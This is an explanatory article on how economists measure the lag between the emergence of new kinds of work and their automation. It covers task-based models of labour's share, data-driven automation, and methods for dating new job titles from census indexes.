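# Measuring the lag between the emergence of new work and its automation

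## What new work, automation and the lag between them mean

New work is paid work of a kind that did not exist before some stated date. Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines. About three-fifths of American employment in 2018 was in job specialties that had appeared since 1940, according to Microeconomic Insights' *The race between automation and new work*, a summary of research by the economist David Autor and three co-authors. Over the same decades, employment shrank in farming, textiles, mining and manufacturing, largely because machines took over work people had done.

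The lag is the number of years between when people are first paid to do a piece of work and when machines have taken it over. To measure it, one must first decide what counts as a piece of work and what counts as taking it over.

### Tasks and jobs

A task is a unit of work that produces output and that either a person or a machine can do, such as connecting a telephone call or checking an invoice. A job is a bundle of tasks. Machines mostly take over work one task at a time. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay from the American think tank EIG, credits the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo with observing that technology seldom replaces a whole job title at once.

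Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, contrast two cases. The automatic telephone switch did nearly everything a switchboard operator did, and demand for operators collapsed. A program that fills in expense reports for academic economists removes one chore and leaves them more time for research or teaching, so demand for them may not fall. To test this more generally, the study compared the text of patents with descriptions of each occupation's tasks, decade by decade since the nineteenth century. Occupations whose tasks were on average more similar to the new inventions later grew more slowly. For a given average, though, an occupation did better when the inventions affected only a few of its tasks.

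The lag between new work and its automation is a property of tasks rather than job titles. A title can remain in use after most of the tasks it once covered are gone, so the year it disappears is a poor guide to when machines took over the work.

### New work

In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) define new work as novel job tasks that demand human labour. Because official statistics record almost nothing about individual tasks, the researchers count job titles instead. A title is new when it first appears in the Census Bureau's index of occupations, which clerks use to classify what people write on their census forms. A title's vintage is the period when it first appeared. For example, "artificial intelligence specialist" belongs to the 2000 vintage and "cybersecurity analyst" to the 2018 vintage. Some new titles come from new technology (wind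 turbine erector), while others come more from changes in taste or income (drama therapist, conference planner).

The share of work that counts as new depends a good deal on the starting date. *What makes new work different from more work?*, MIT's summary of the 2026 research, counts from 1970 and puts 18% of American workers in new work between 2011 and 2023. The three-fifths figure counts from 1940. It also rests on a cruder method, which assumes that employment within an occupation is spread in proportion to its new and old titles, whereas the 18% comes from what workers wrote down.

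### Automation, assistance and the labour share

A machine can also help a person who goes on doing the work. Economists call this augmentation, and unlike automation, it doesn't end the lag. The two are easier to tell apart for tasks than for jobs. For example, a translator who used to both draft and correct every sentence might now only correct a program's drafts. The drafting has been automated, but the job as a whole has only changed.

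Autor and his co-authors sorted patents by whether they could replace an occupation's labour (automation) or add to what the occupation produces (augmentation). Some patents did both, and many did neither. The researchers report in Microeconomic Insights that new job titles tended to appear where augmenting inventions had clustered, and that demand for workers rose there. Automating inventions lowered demand and did not predict new titles.

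The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. In the United States it has fallen by about 6 percentage points since the early 2000s, a drop of roughly 10%, which implies that it stood near 60% beforehand. Autor and colleagues point out that standard models of production do not easily explain such a steep fall, because machines in those models replace people gradually. Models that divide production into tasks explain it better, because a machine can replace people completely in one task, and the income from that task then goes to the machine's owner.

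Taken alone, a task model of this kind also wrongly predicts that labour's share can only fall and that people will crowd into an ever narrower range of activities. The share has risen in some decades and fallen in others, and the variety of work has grown. Autor and colleagues argue that the model is missing new work, because new human tasks offset some of those lost to automation.

### The lag and its two parts

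The lag is the number of years from a task's creation to its automation. It has two parts. The technical lag runs from the task's creation to the first machine that can do it acceptably. The adoption delay runs from then to the year when machines do half of the task's volume.

The lag depends on whether it is measured to the date when a machine can do the work or to the date when machines do much of it. In an invented example, a delivery company first pays clerks in 2004 to look at customers' photographs of damaged parcels and decide which claims are genuine. In 2016 a program appears that judges the photographs about as well as the clerks, and by 2025 programs judge half of all such photographs. Someone who follows computer science would say the lag was 12 years, and someone who follows payrolls would say 21. Both would be right, because the first is measuring when a program could do the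 work and the second when programs had taken over half of it.

The table compares this case with two others. In the second case, only the program's arrival date changes, and in the third, the takeover date changes too.

| Invented case | People first paid | First capable machine | Machines do half | Technical lag | Adoption delay | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As told above | 2004 | 2016 | 2025 | 12 | 9 | 21 |
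| Program arrives earlier | 2004 | 2008 | 2025 | 4 | 17 | 21 |
| Program predates the task | 2004 | 2001 | 2010 | −3 | 9 | 6 |

With the earlier program, the technical lag is a third as long, but the clerks keep their work for the same amount of time. An analyst who looked only at what machines could do would report a large speed-up that made no difference to the clerks.

The 50% threshold is a convention. A 100% threshold would date automation to the departure of the last worker, which may never happen. The essay *full automation is a slippery metric*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the hypothetical example of Hilda, the last human involved in making films. She is cheap to employ and good at some small part of the process, so the studio keeps her for years after machines do nearly all the rest. A 90% threshold would also be defensible and would give a longer lag, but any comparison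 over time must use the same threshold throughout.

The adoption delay exists because employers care about cost as well as capability. In the model in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), a firm gives a task to AI only when computing power plus human checking and correction costs no more than having a person do the whole task. Suppose, with invented figures, that a task takes one hour at a wage of $30 and that checking the machine's version takes fifteen minutes. The checking costs $7.50, so the firm will switch only if the computing costs $22.50 or less. A task can therefore stay with a person even when a machine is able to do it. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which a long tail of tasks stays with people because they are more cost-effective at the going price of computing.

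Reorganisation also takes time. In *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil (2026) notes that factories needed more than forty years to redesign their floors around electricity.

Some obstacles are harder to classify as adoption delay or technical lag. *where is my ten minute agi*, an essay from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses email as an example. Language models write plausible emails faster than anyone can type, but a model without access to a person's calendar or last week's conversation cannot answer most of the emails that person receives. If the task is writing readable prose, a capable machine exists and the wait is an adoption delay, but if the task is dealing with the mail, the same years count as technical lag because no capable machine existed yet. The boundary between the two depends on how the task is described, so an estimate needs that description written down before anyone looks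 up dates.

### When the machine comes first

In the table's last row, the technical lag is negative. The program existed in 2001, perhaps built to assess photographs of damaged cars, and could already judge parcels when the first clerk started in 2004. People can still get paid for such a task, because the employer may not know of the program, trust it, or find it cheap enough. The whole time they do the task then falls within the adoption delay. The lag between the task's emergence and its automation cannot be negative, because machines cannot do half of a task that nobody does yet.

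Farboodi and colleagues describe how negative technical lags might become common. AI systems learn from data, and a new task has none. People need far fewer examples, so they have an advantage at first, but they lose it as their work produces data that machines can learn from. If a new task closely resembles older ones, however, a system trained on those can do it almost immediately.

Farboodi and colleagues suggest that which of these outcomes occurs depends on how fast new tasks appear compared with how well data from old tasks carries over to new ones. If new tasks appear quickly, the most similar existing tasks are also recent and poorly documented, so people keep their advantage over machines. If new tasks appear slowly, the most similar tasks have long records, and machines are ready to do the new ones. An economy that invents less new work might therefore also lose it to automation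 sooner. They offer this as a sketch for an extension of their model and do not test it against data.

### Why the length of the lag matters

Even if people always moved on to new tasks as machines took the old ones, the economy's need for them would depend partly on how long they kept each task. A task that people keep for four years supports far less employment over time than one they keep for forty. If 100 equally large new tasks appear every year, people hold 4,000 of them at any moment when the lag is forty years, and 400 when it is four. The lag and the pace at which new tasks appear together determine labour's share of income.

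Expectations differ sharply, and one is that new work will keep sustaining demand for people, as it has since 1940. Autor and colleagues explain that new tasks call for scarce expertise, which people acquire. Tawil counts Autor as a conditional optimist, who thinks this outcome is possible if institutions support it, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen as a confident optimist.

The opposite expectation is that machines will learn new tasks as fast as they appear, which would bring the lag close to zero. Tawil places Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and the economist Anton Korinek near this view. Amodei would "bet pretty strongly against" new jobs fully making up for those lost.

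Much of the rest of the argument is about the adoption delay. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Tawil puts among "the patient", expect AI's economic effects to take decades, largely because organisations change slowly and unreliable systems need checking. Someone could accept that and still believe the technical lag is shrinking towards zero.

### No direct measurement

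Economists do not seem to have published an estimate of the lag, and the nearest figures measure something else.

*New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026), a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports the closest measure of this lag. Tarek Hassan, Aakash Kalyani and Pascual Restrepo traced 6,259 technologies through patents, Wikipedia and 300 million job advertisements, and found that a technology's presence in the labour market peaks 35 years after its introduction. That period begins when a technology is introduced, whereas the lag begins when a new task emerges, and the peak may have nothing to do with automation.

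Another possible measure of the lag is the turnover of job titles. *Longitudinal Complex Dynamics of Labour Markets Reveal Increasing Polarisation* (2022) examines five editions of an official American catalogue of occupations, published between 1939 and 1991, and reports that 1.67% of titles appeared or disappeared per year. If every title had that chance of vanishing each year, titles would last 60 years on average. This figure doesn't measure the lag between new work and its automation, because titles also vanish through renaming and merging, and many survive long after machines have taken over their main tasks.

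An estimate of the lag must therefore combine separate records: lists of occupations for the task's creation, patents or tests of machines for the first capable machine, and data on use or employment for the takeover. These records describe different units and are updated on different schedules. The Census Bureau adds a title only once enough people report it, and companies were paying people to protect their computer networks well before 2018. *NLP Occupational Emergence Analysis* (2026), a study of American résumés, presents evidence that the vocabulary of a new profession can settle within a month, while O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, refreshes its skill descriptions every five years and last revised its list of occupations in 2019.

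Esposito and Zhang find that payroll data record job cuts at established firms promptly but work at new firms late, so for years the data overstate how much work has disappeared. The same delay makes the lag between the emergence of new work and its automation look shorter than it was, because the data record the start late and the end on time.

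## How the lag determines labour's share of income

If a hundred new tasks emerge each year and each is automated after forty years, people hold 4,000 tasks. Labour's share of national income then depends on how many tasks machines hold and how much money goes to each task. *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) models how these quantities are related. *The Race Between Machine and Man* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2016, revised 2017) had already worked through the algebra.

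### Tasks on a line

Firms in the model make one final product by combining many tasks. The tasks lie in order of age along a line that is always one unit long, so a stretch of length 0.3 holds 30% of all tasks in use. The newest task sits at a point N and the oldest at N − 1. When an inventor adds a task, N moves to the right and the oldest task drops off the left end. A new task is therefore a better version of an old one. The paper's examples of methods that modern production can no longer use include power looms and nineteenth-century bookkeeping.

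Machines can do the tasks from N − 1 up to a point I, and only people can do those from I to N. Labour's task share is the length of this second range, n = N − I. Automation reduces n by raising I, and new work increases n by raising N, so each year n changes by the creation rate minus the automation rate.

In the model, people can do every task on the line and are more productive at newer ones, while a machine is equally productive at every task it can do. These assumptions give people their advantage in new work, and the model's more hopeful results depend on them. The economist Wassily Leontief speculated in 1983 that workers might be displaced as horses were by the engine. Acemoglu and Restrepo reply that people, unlike horses, have an advantage in new and more complex tasks, but they assume this advantage in the model and do not test it there.

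### From a share of tasks to a share of income

In the simplest case, the paper's first corollary, labour's share of income is exactly n. This case assumes a unit elasticity of substitution, meaning that when a task gets cheaper, firms buy just enough more of it to keep their spending on it unchanged. Firms then spend the same amount on every task. Workers receive what firms spend on the tasks people do, and the owners of machines receive the rest. With n = 0.6, workers receive 60% of income, roughly the share American workers received at the start of this century.

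The corollary also assumes that people are equally productive at all tasks, but labour's share is n whatever their productivities are, as long as spending per task is constant.

With other elasticities the two numbers drift apart. The paper's equations for the markets in labour and capital imply that, in the long run,

labour's share = 1 − (1 − n) × (R/B)^(1 − σ)

where R is the cost of renting a unit of capital, B is what that cost would be if machines did everything, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Suppose n is 0.6, σ is 0.5 and R is 10% above B. Labour's share comes out at 0.58. Treating it as equal to n is a fair approximation for values like these, and labour's share still rises and falls with n.

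Some evidence supports the model's account of how tasks affect workers. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2024), in *Tasks At Work*, followed 500 groups of American workers, sorted by characteristics such as age, sex and race, from 1980 to 2016. When a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its wages fell 12% relative to other groups and its hours per adult fell 8.2%. When a group gained 10% in new tasks, its relative wages rose 8.5% and its hours rose 26%. Together, automation and new tasks accounted for 67% to 84% of the change in wages between groups. These estimates compare groups with one another, so they cannot show what happened to wages or to labour's share across the whole economy.

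### Deriving the lag

Suppose creation and automation both proceed at the same constant rate, which the paper writes as Δ. N and I then move right at the same speed, and the distance between them stays at n. A task created today starts at N. Machines take it over when I reaches its position, and I has exactly n to travel. The lag is therefore

lag = n / creation rate.

Acemoglu and Restrepo mention this result only briefly, in a section about inventors' profits. They add that machines then perform the task for (1 − n) / Δ years, until it drops out of production.

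With n = 0.6 and a creation rate of 0.01 a year, the lag is 60 years. Machines do the task for another 40, and it goes out of use a century after it appeared. If creation and automation both double, the lag falls to 30 years and labour's share stays at 0.6. If automation alone doubles, n falls by 0.01 a year, and labour's share is down to 0.5 after ten years. (All of these rates are invented round numbers.)

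The formula holds on a steady path, but not while the economy is adjusting to a change. The table shows where the economy stands thirty years after each of several changes, assuming that nothing counteracts them.

| What changes in year 0 | Creation rate | Automation rate | Labour's share in year 30 | Lag of the tasks automated in year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 60 years |
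| Both rates double | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 30 years |
| Only automation doubles | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 30 years |
| Only creation halves | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 60 years |

If the lag has shrunk from 60 years to 30, labour's share may be unchanged or may have halved. The two cases give identical lags for the first thirty years after the change, because all the tasks that machines take over in that time were created before it. In the bottom row, where people create new work more slowly, labour's share falls by a quarter in thirty years while the measured lag stays the same. The lag starts to change only in year 60, when machines reach the first tasks created after the slowdown.

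The lag alone does not determine labour's share. Calculating the share also requires the creation rate, both today and when the tasks that machines are now taking over were new. Acemoglu and Restrepo make a related point about the recent fall in the American labour share, which either faster automation or slower creation of new work could explain. They expect slower creation to come with weak growth in output and wages.

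The lag can also matter when n is constant. In an extension with two kinds of worker, highly skilled people are best at new tasks, and less skilled people catch up as a task becomes standardised. American data fit this pattern: occupations with many new job titles began with more educated workers, and the average schooling of their workers fell over the following decades. Catching up takes calendar time, so if tasks are created and automated twice as fast, every task on the line is half as old and less skilled workers have had half as long to learn it. Labour as a whole still gets 60% of income, but less skilled workers get a smaller part of that share.

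### Capability and use in the model

The derivation so far assumes that firms automate a task as soon as machines can do it, so the adoption delay is zero. The model also allows for a delay, because firms automate a task only when the machine costs less than the wage divided by the worker's productivity at that task.

Suppose again that the creation rate is 0.01, that machines can do all but the newest 45% of tasks, and that the newest 60% are still cheaper with people. The technical lag is then 45 years and the adoption delay is 15, so the lag is 60 years. Labour's share in the simplest case is 0.6, because it depends on the tasks people actually perform. If inventors now cut the technical lag to 20 years, the adoption delay grows to 40. The lag stays at 60 years, and wages, employment and labour's share do not change.

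This account of the adoption delay is narrow because cost is the only thing that holds firms back. In it, firms don't have to reorganise factories or overcome distrust of new systems, and a task passes to machines all at once.

### Automation in order of age

The model also has machines take over tasks strictly from oldest to newest. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge in their conclusion that the tasks automated in reality may be in the middle of that range.

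The number of tasks that people hold, n, still equals the creation rate times the average time people keep them, whatever order they lose them in. But that average covers all tasks, including those that people keep until the work itself goes out of use.

Suppose the creation rate is 0.01, and machines take over half of all tasks at age 20, while people do the other half until those tasks drop out of use at age 100. People then do a task for 60 years on average, so n is 0.6, as before. A researcher who leaves out the tasks that machines never take over will find a lag of 20 years, multiply it by 0.01 and wrongly conclude that labour's share is 0.2.

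Without strict ordering, a new task may also replace one that people were still doing. It then adds nothing to n, because people gain one task and lose another. In the example just given, half of the new tasks replace work people were still doing, so n holds steady even though the automation rate is only 0.005.

### Why wages can rise as labour's share falls

Suppose machines permanently take over a tenth of all tasks, so that n falls from 0.6 to 0.5. People crowd into fewer tasks, which lowers wages, but production also gets cheaper, which raises demand for the work that people still do. If the machines are only slightly cheaper than the workers they replace, the first effect is larger and wages fall. Acemoglu and Restrepo stress that workers have more to fear in the short run from mediocre automation than from brilliant automation.

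The long run is different because the amount of capital changes. Automation raises the return on capital, so people invest more until the return falls back to its original level. In this model the long-run return depends on how patient savers are, how fast machines wear out and how fast the economy grows, but not on n. Since a unit of capital ends up earning what it earned before, the whole productivity gain goes to workers. The long-run rise in the wage equals the productivity gain divided by labour's share, so a 3% gain with a share of 0.6 raises wages by 5%.

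Labour's share still falls, because there is now much more capital and the income from it has grown faster than wages. An illustrative calculation of the size of these changes uses the paper's equations. It assumes a unit elasticity, fixed hours of work, a cost of capital about 10% above B, and human productivity that rises along the line fast enough to give growth of 2% a year.

| | n = 0.6 | n = 0.5 |
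|---|---|---|
| Wage | 100 | 107 |
| Total output | 100 | 128 |
| Labour's income | 60 | 64 |
| Capital's income | 40 | 64 |

Workers are 7% better off and owners of capital 60%. In the full model, hours would also fall, because employment moves in the same direction as n.

The result holds only if savers keep investing until the return on capital comes back down, which can take years, and if the machines are substantially cheaper than people at the tasks in question. If they are barely cheaper, the long-run wage ends up about where it started.

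### What pulls n back

So far the two rates have been taken as given, but in the full model they depend on what inventors find profitable. A fixed number of scientists work either on automating old tasks or on creating new ones, whichever pays better. Scientists move into automation when it pays more, which lowers n, and into creating new tasks when that pays more, which raises n. The economy is in balance when both kinds of work pay the same.

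The reward for an invention depends on how much cost it saves. Automating the next task saves the difference between the cost of a person and the cost of a machine in the oldest task that people still do. Creating a new task saves the difference between the cost of doing an old task by machine and the cost of having a person do its replacement.

In the last table's invented economy, automating the next task at n = 0.6 cuts its cost by 35%, and a new task cuts the cost of the one it replaces by 54%. At n = 0.5, these savings fall to 26% and 50%. The saving from automation falls more because people have moved to newer tasks, where they are more productive. Scientists therefore shift towards creating new tasks, and n rises again.

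The paper's abstract describes this as automation discouraging further automation and encouraging new tasks. The encouragement is only relative, because once capital has adjusted, higher wages make new tasks for people less profitable than they were, but the profitability of automation falls by more.

Where n settles depends on the kind of shock. After a lucky run of automating inventions, labour's share and employment return to their old levels. If automating becomes permanently easier, the same forces stop the fall but leave n lower. Suppose each scientist in the invented economy becomes able to automate about a third more tasks a year. The new balance is near n = 0.5. Keeping automation going takes fewer scientists, so more create tasks and the creation rate rises from 0.010 to about 0.011. The lag drops from 60 years to about 46, mostly because n is lower.

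Acemoglu and Restrepo prove that the economy returns to balance, but they don't show how quickly. Under most assumptions about savers, they prove the return only for small departures from balance. The theorem would hold even if the return took fifty years, which would be of little help to people working now.

### When the pull fails

If capital is cheap enough in the long run, machines can do even the newest tasks for less than people can. Inventing work for people is then unprofitable, so n and labour's share both go to zero. This outcome is called Leontief's "horse equilibrium". An economy that starts with a healthy balance can fall into it if savers become much more patient or if production becomes much more efficient overall. Very fast growth also raises this risk, because inventors who expect wages to rise sharply see little profit in a task that only people can do.

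The pull also depends on who owns the profits from inventions. In the main model, an inventor who displaces an older technology must compensate its owner, so the reward equals the saving in cost. Acemoglu and Restrepo also try the more usual assumption in growth theory, that the newcomer takes the market without paying the previous owner.

The lag directly affects how much inventors earn. The creator of a new task earns money from it until machines take it over, which is 60 years in the running example. The creator of an automating machine earns for the 40 years until the task drops off the line. If a burst of automation cuts n to 0.5, each of them earns for 50 years. This makes new tasks a worse investment and machines a better one, so automation encourages more automation. In the model, if automating is equally hard everywhere on the line, no mixed economy is stable, and n drifts to zero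 or to one. A mixed economy can be stable only if automation gets sufficiently harder as machines approach the newest tasks.

The main question is whether recent tasks are harder to automate than old ones. *The Race between Man and Machine* assumes they are but doesn't explain why.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) works out a case in which the resistance disappears. It supposes that computing power can do all economically valuable work. People may still keep some tasks that the economy does not need in order to grow, but their wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to replace them, and labour's share of income goes to zero. The equality between n and labour's share fails here because spending no longer divides evenly among tasks.

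### When machines learn from data

One reason why new tasks might resist automation is that machines have had no chance to learn them. Farboodi and colleagues model this. Doing a task leaves a record, so the stock of data about a task grows by the amount of it that the economy produces each year. The productivity of machines at the task is

f × D^η

where D is the stock of data, f measures how useful data are for that task, and η is a number between 0 and 1. Because η is less than 1, each further record helps less than the one before. People's productivity is constant, so firms switch once enough data have built up to make the machine cheaper.

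Machines become worth using for a task once a certain amount of data on it has accumulated. The lag is that amount divided by the amount the task generates each year. A task that needs 60 years' worth of its own data has a lag of 60 years if prices stay the same and the task remains in use that long.

The lag depends heavily on the price of computing, though. If the cost of computing halves relative to wages, machines need to be only half as productive to be worth using. With η at 0.2, the value in the paper's simulations, reaching half the productivity takes one thirty-second of the data, so a lag of 60 years drops to less than two. With η at 0.5, it drops to 15. The drop is larger when η is low because extra data then add little productivity, and machines spend most of the 60 years slowly approaching the threshold. This rough calculation is not in the paper and ignores the changes in wages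 that would follow, but it suggests that a lag measured when computing was expensive is a poor guide to the lag when computing is cheap.

The order in which machines take over tasks also changes, depending less on a task's age than on the volume of work, the usefulness of the records and the price of computing. A new task that millions of people do every day can be automated before an old one that few people do. Farboodi and colleagues suggest that f is high for tasks that leave dense records, such as video, and low for long procedures with rare feedback.

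The model also lets data from one task help with another, and weights set how much each task gains from every other. If data from every task helps with every other, directly or through a chain of similar tasks, machines eventually do all the tasks that exist today. Without such help between tasks, automation can stop partway, provided that tasks are very easy to substitute for one another and differ enough in how well they use data. Wages then grow without limit, but labour's share still goes to zero because capital becomes ever more productive at the tasks it performs.

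All this may happen slowly. With a fixed amount of capital and no borrowing, the fraction of tasks that people do eventually shrinks as a power of time. At η = 0.2, each halving of the fraction takes sixteen times as long as the one before. Stronger links within a data-rich part of the economy, such as software, can even delay automation elsewhere, because that part draws in the capital. But if people in the model can invest in more machines, so that capital is no longer fixed, the economy becomes fully automated in finite time.

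Those theorems all concern a fixed set of tasks. Farboodi and colleagues discuss new tasks only informally, in their conclusion and a short appendix, where they argue that people's lead depends on how quickly new tasks are created and on the amount of borrowing.

Suppose again that machines need sixty years' worth of data about a task, but that every task can now use half of the data from one similar task, which sits 0.2 behind it on the line. Prices are constant, and every task produces data at the same speed.

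| Creation rate | Age of the similar task when the new one appears | Lag | n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 40 years | 27 years | 0.13 |
| 0.01 | 20 years | 33 years | 0.33 |
| 0.02 | 10 years | 37 years | 0.73 |

With no borrowing, the lag would be 60 years in the first two rows. In the third, tasks go out of use after 50 years, so machines would never take them over. Borrowing lets machines take over sooner, and the lag is shortest when new tasks are rare, because the similar task then has a longer record. If the creation rate fell below about 0.0017, machines could do each new task on the day it appeared.

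If an economy doubles its creation of new work and stays in balance, the race model predicts half the lag and the same n, whereas the data model predicts a slightly longer lag and more than double the n. The models differ in what limits automation. Scientists in the race model can always automate the next task, but in the data model they have to wait until people have done the work for long enough. Comparing fields could help to tell which model is closer to the truth. If data are the limit, automation should take longer in fields where new tasks appear quickly, after allowing for the price of computing and the volume of work.

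## Dating the arrival of new work

Calculating the lag requires a start date for the work, but no official register records when tasks begin. The nearest substitute is the date a job title first appears in the Census Bureau's index, which the Bureau revises about once a decade. That date is usable but tends to be late, sometimes by decades, and the number of titles added in each revision depends partly on how much effort the Bureau put into it.

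### How a title enters the index

The Census Bureau's Alphabetical Index lists about 35,000 detailed titles, each under one of several hundred occupation codes. When clerks repeatedly find an answer on the census forms that fits no existing title, they report it to their managers, who decide whether the work is distinct enough and common enough to be listed, according to *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024). The Bureau sets no numerical threshold, according to an earlier draft of the same study (Autor, Salomons and Seegmiller, 2021).

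The review keeps out eccentric answers but delays the recording of new titles. "Sommelier" entered the index in 2010 and "mental-health counselor" in 1970, though people had been earning a living at both for years. In an extreme case, the Wright brothers each gave their occupation as bicycle merchant in the 1900 census and as "Inventor, aeroplane" in 1910. "Airplane designer" did not appear in the index until the 1950 edition. That edition includes every title that clerks recognised between 1940 and 1949, so the title's recognition can be dated only to that decade.

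To see whether the index lags behind ordinary usage, Autor and his co-authors counted how often each new title appeared in English-language books digitised by Google. The median title entered the index at about the time its use in books peaked, or in the decade before, so the Bureau usually adds a title before its use declines. But a title can be in use for a long time before it peaks, so the test gives little idea of how many years pass between someone first doing the work for pay and the title entering the index.

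### Telling new titles from reworded ones

The Bureau doesn't mark its additions, so researchers have to find new titles by comparing each edition with the one before. This is harder because the Bureau also renames jobs, rephrases them and removes gendered forms between editions.

In the procedure described in the 2021 draft, a program first reduces variants such as "salesman", "salesperson" and "sales work" to one root. It then discards titles that match an entry in the previous edition and suggests the three most similar old titles for each of the rest. A person makes most of the decisions about which titles are new. Of roughly 274,000 entries in the editions from 1940 to 2018, Autor and colleagues judged 28,315 to be new.

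They count a title as new if it narrows an existing one ("clinical psychologist", 1950), adds a tool ("bookkeeping clerk, machine", 1970) or adds a qualification ("licensed addiction counselor", 2018). They do not count a title that merges or rewords old ones. They exclude "software applications developer" because "software developer" already existed, and "ad taker" because it replaced two more specific kinds of ad taker.

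Some of these judgments are debatable. Clerks had been operating bookkeeping machines since early in the century, so 1970 is when the index first made the distinction, long after the task began. Many additions also just divide an old trade more finely. The 1940 index had 84 titles for car mechanics, and the nearest equivalent in 2018 had 134. The additions include "hybrid car mechanic", which describes work nobody could have done in 1940, but brake-repair titles also rose from four to nine, and a brake specialist may do much of what a general mechanic used to do. Dating a task therefore requires checking the duties behind a title to see whether any of them were new.

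### From titles to workers

A list of new job titles does not show how many people hold them, because the public census files keep only the broad occupation code. In *Technological Adaptation, Cities, and New Work* (working paper 2009, published 2011), the economist Jeffrey Lin estimates this number by multiplying an occupation's total employment by the fraction of its titles that are new. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, he counts 5% of its workers as doing new work, which is 50,000 people in an occupation with a million workers.

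Lin compared lists of jobs over three periods. For 1965 to 1977 and 1977 to 1991, he used successive editions of the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a Labor Department catalogue with about 12,700 entries. For 1990 to 2000, he used the census index, which has about 30,900. Official conversion tables helped him remove old jobs that had been given new names. From the 1991 list, he removed 310 of these and kept 830 jobs as new.

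Lin's method depends on the assumption that workers are spread evenly over titles. He tested it on a survey from April 1971 in which coders had given individual workers detailed titles from the 1977 catalogue. The share of an occupation's titles that were new accounted for 64% of the variation between occupations in actual new-title employment, and for 87% when he counted only titles that appeared in the survey. New titles in that sample had more workers on average than old ones, so his method would have understated new work.

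The 1940 census, for which researchers have everyone's written answers, lets them compare the share of an occupation's titles that are new with the share of its workers employed in those titles. In the 2021 draft, a title share one percentage point higher went with an employment share only 0.23 points higher, and the title share explained about 12% of the variation in the employment share. The two measures agreed much better when the researchers ranked occupations from least to most new work. Counting titles therefore seems a fair guide to which occupations have the most new work, but a poor guide to how much they have.

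### Matching workers' own descriptions

In their 2026 study, Autor and colleagues name three limits of the older method. It gives a new title its full share of workers at once, but employment builds up over years and may fade. It assigns the same share of new work to an occupation everywhere in the country, although new work is more common in cities. And it cannot be used to compare people in new work with others in the same occupation.

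To address this, the researchers went back to what people wrote on their forms. They obtained the confidential answers to the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual survey, for 2011 and 2014 to 2023, covering some 18 million workers. For earlier decades they used the complete 1940 and 1950 censuses. A program corrects the spelling of each answer, scores its similarity from 0 to 1 against every index title under the same occupation code, and assigns the worker to the highest-scoring title.

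For the old censuses, a language model represents each phrase by its meaning, so differently worded descriptions of the same job can score well. This method could not be used in the secure facility that holds the recent answers, so the score there depends on how many three-letter fragments the two phrases share. "Wind turbine tech" would match "technician, wind turbine" because they share most of their fragments.

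To be cautious, the researchers count a worker as doing old work if the best match is a new title but its score is below 0.5 in the recent data, or 0.7 in the historical data. They report that their findings hold when they change the recent cut-off. Because they classify each worker individually, they can also show that new titles pay slightly more than old ones in the same occupation, and that the gap is smaller for older vintages.

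Matching introduces its own bias, which the 2021 draft had already reported in the 1940 data. People in specialised jobs may write down a general title, while generalists have little reason to write a specialised one. New titles are also harder to link to what people write. Both problems cause new work to be counted as old, so the matched figures are more likely to be too low than too high.

### The series, and why the figures disagree

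The main estimates of how much American work is new differ in their starting dates, catalogues and methods.

| Workers employed in | Titles new since | Method | Share in new titles | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 1930 | matched answers | 2.2% | Autor and colleagues, 2026 |
| 1950 | 1940 | matched answers | 4.9% | the same |
| 1950 | 1930 | matched answers | 7.2% | the same |
| 1980 | 1965 | title counts | 8.5% | Lin |
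| 1990 | 1977 | title counts | 8.2% | the same |
| 2000 | 1990 | title counts | 4.4% | the same |
| 2011–2023 | 1970 | matched answers | 18.3% | Autor and colleagues, 2026 |
| 2011–2023 | 1970 | title counts | 32.8% | the same |
| 2018 | 1940 | title counts | about 60% | Autor and colleagues, 2024 |

The first two rows cover only the 1.8 million workers whom the researchers could trace from one census to the next. Men are easier to trace because the linking relies on surnames.

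The last three rows help explain the gap between the two best-known figures, 60% and 18%. Moving the starting date from 1940 to 1970, while still counting titles, lowers the share from about 60% to 33%, and then switching to matched answers lowers it to 18%. The starting date therefore accounts for roughly 27 points of the gap and the method for 15. This split is approximate, partly because the studies treat leftover categories differently. When the Bureau divides an occupation into specialities, it often adds a catch-all entry such as "computer consultant, not specified". The 2024 study counts these entries as new, while the 2026 study counts them as old because they would otherwise attract many vague answers.

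The two methods differ most for sales, where 45% of titles are new since 1970 but only 7% of workers match a new title. The index can list a separate title for each product sold, while most salespeople probably just write "sales". For technicians, both methods give about 39%. In health services, the title count is too low, with 43% of titles being new while 54% of workers match a new title.

Nobody has matched recent answers to titles from before the 1970s, because the Bureau revised its occupation codes too heavily between 1970 and 1980. If title counts exaggerate as much over the longer period as they do since 1970, about a third of American workers in 2018 were in titles added since 1940, rather than three-fifths. This estimate only scales one ratio by another, and the exaggeration may be smaller for older titles because they have had longer to fill up with workers.

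Other discrepancies are less interesting. The 2021 draft gave 63%, while the published article gives roughly 60%. An appendix to the 2026 study gives 5.96% as the share of workers in all new work since 1970, but its own table gives that figure for new titles linked to technology.

Lin compared catalogues that are 12, 14 and 10 years apart. Divided by those intervals, his three shares come to 0.7%, 0.6% and 0.4% of workers a year. This is a gentler decline than in the undivided figures, which seem to show the creation of new work halving in the 1990s. The last drop coincides with the switch from the Labor Department's catalogue to the census index, and Lin himself warns against reading the three figures as a trend. The middle figure also depends heavily on how new titles are identified. Lin's original and alternative procedures found 840 and 814 new titles for 1990 to 2000, but 830 and 89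 for 1977 to 1991.

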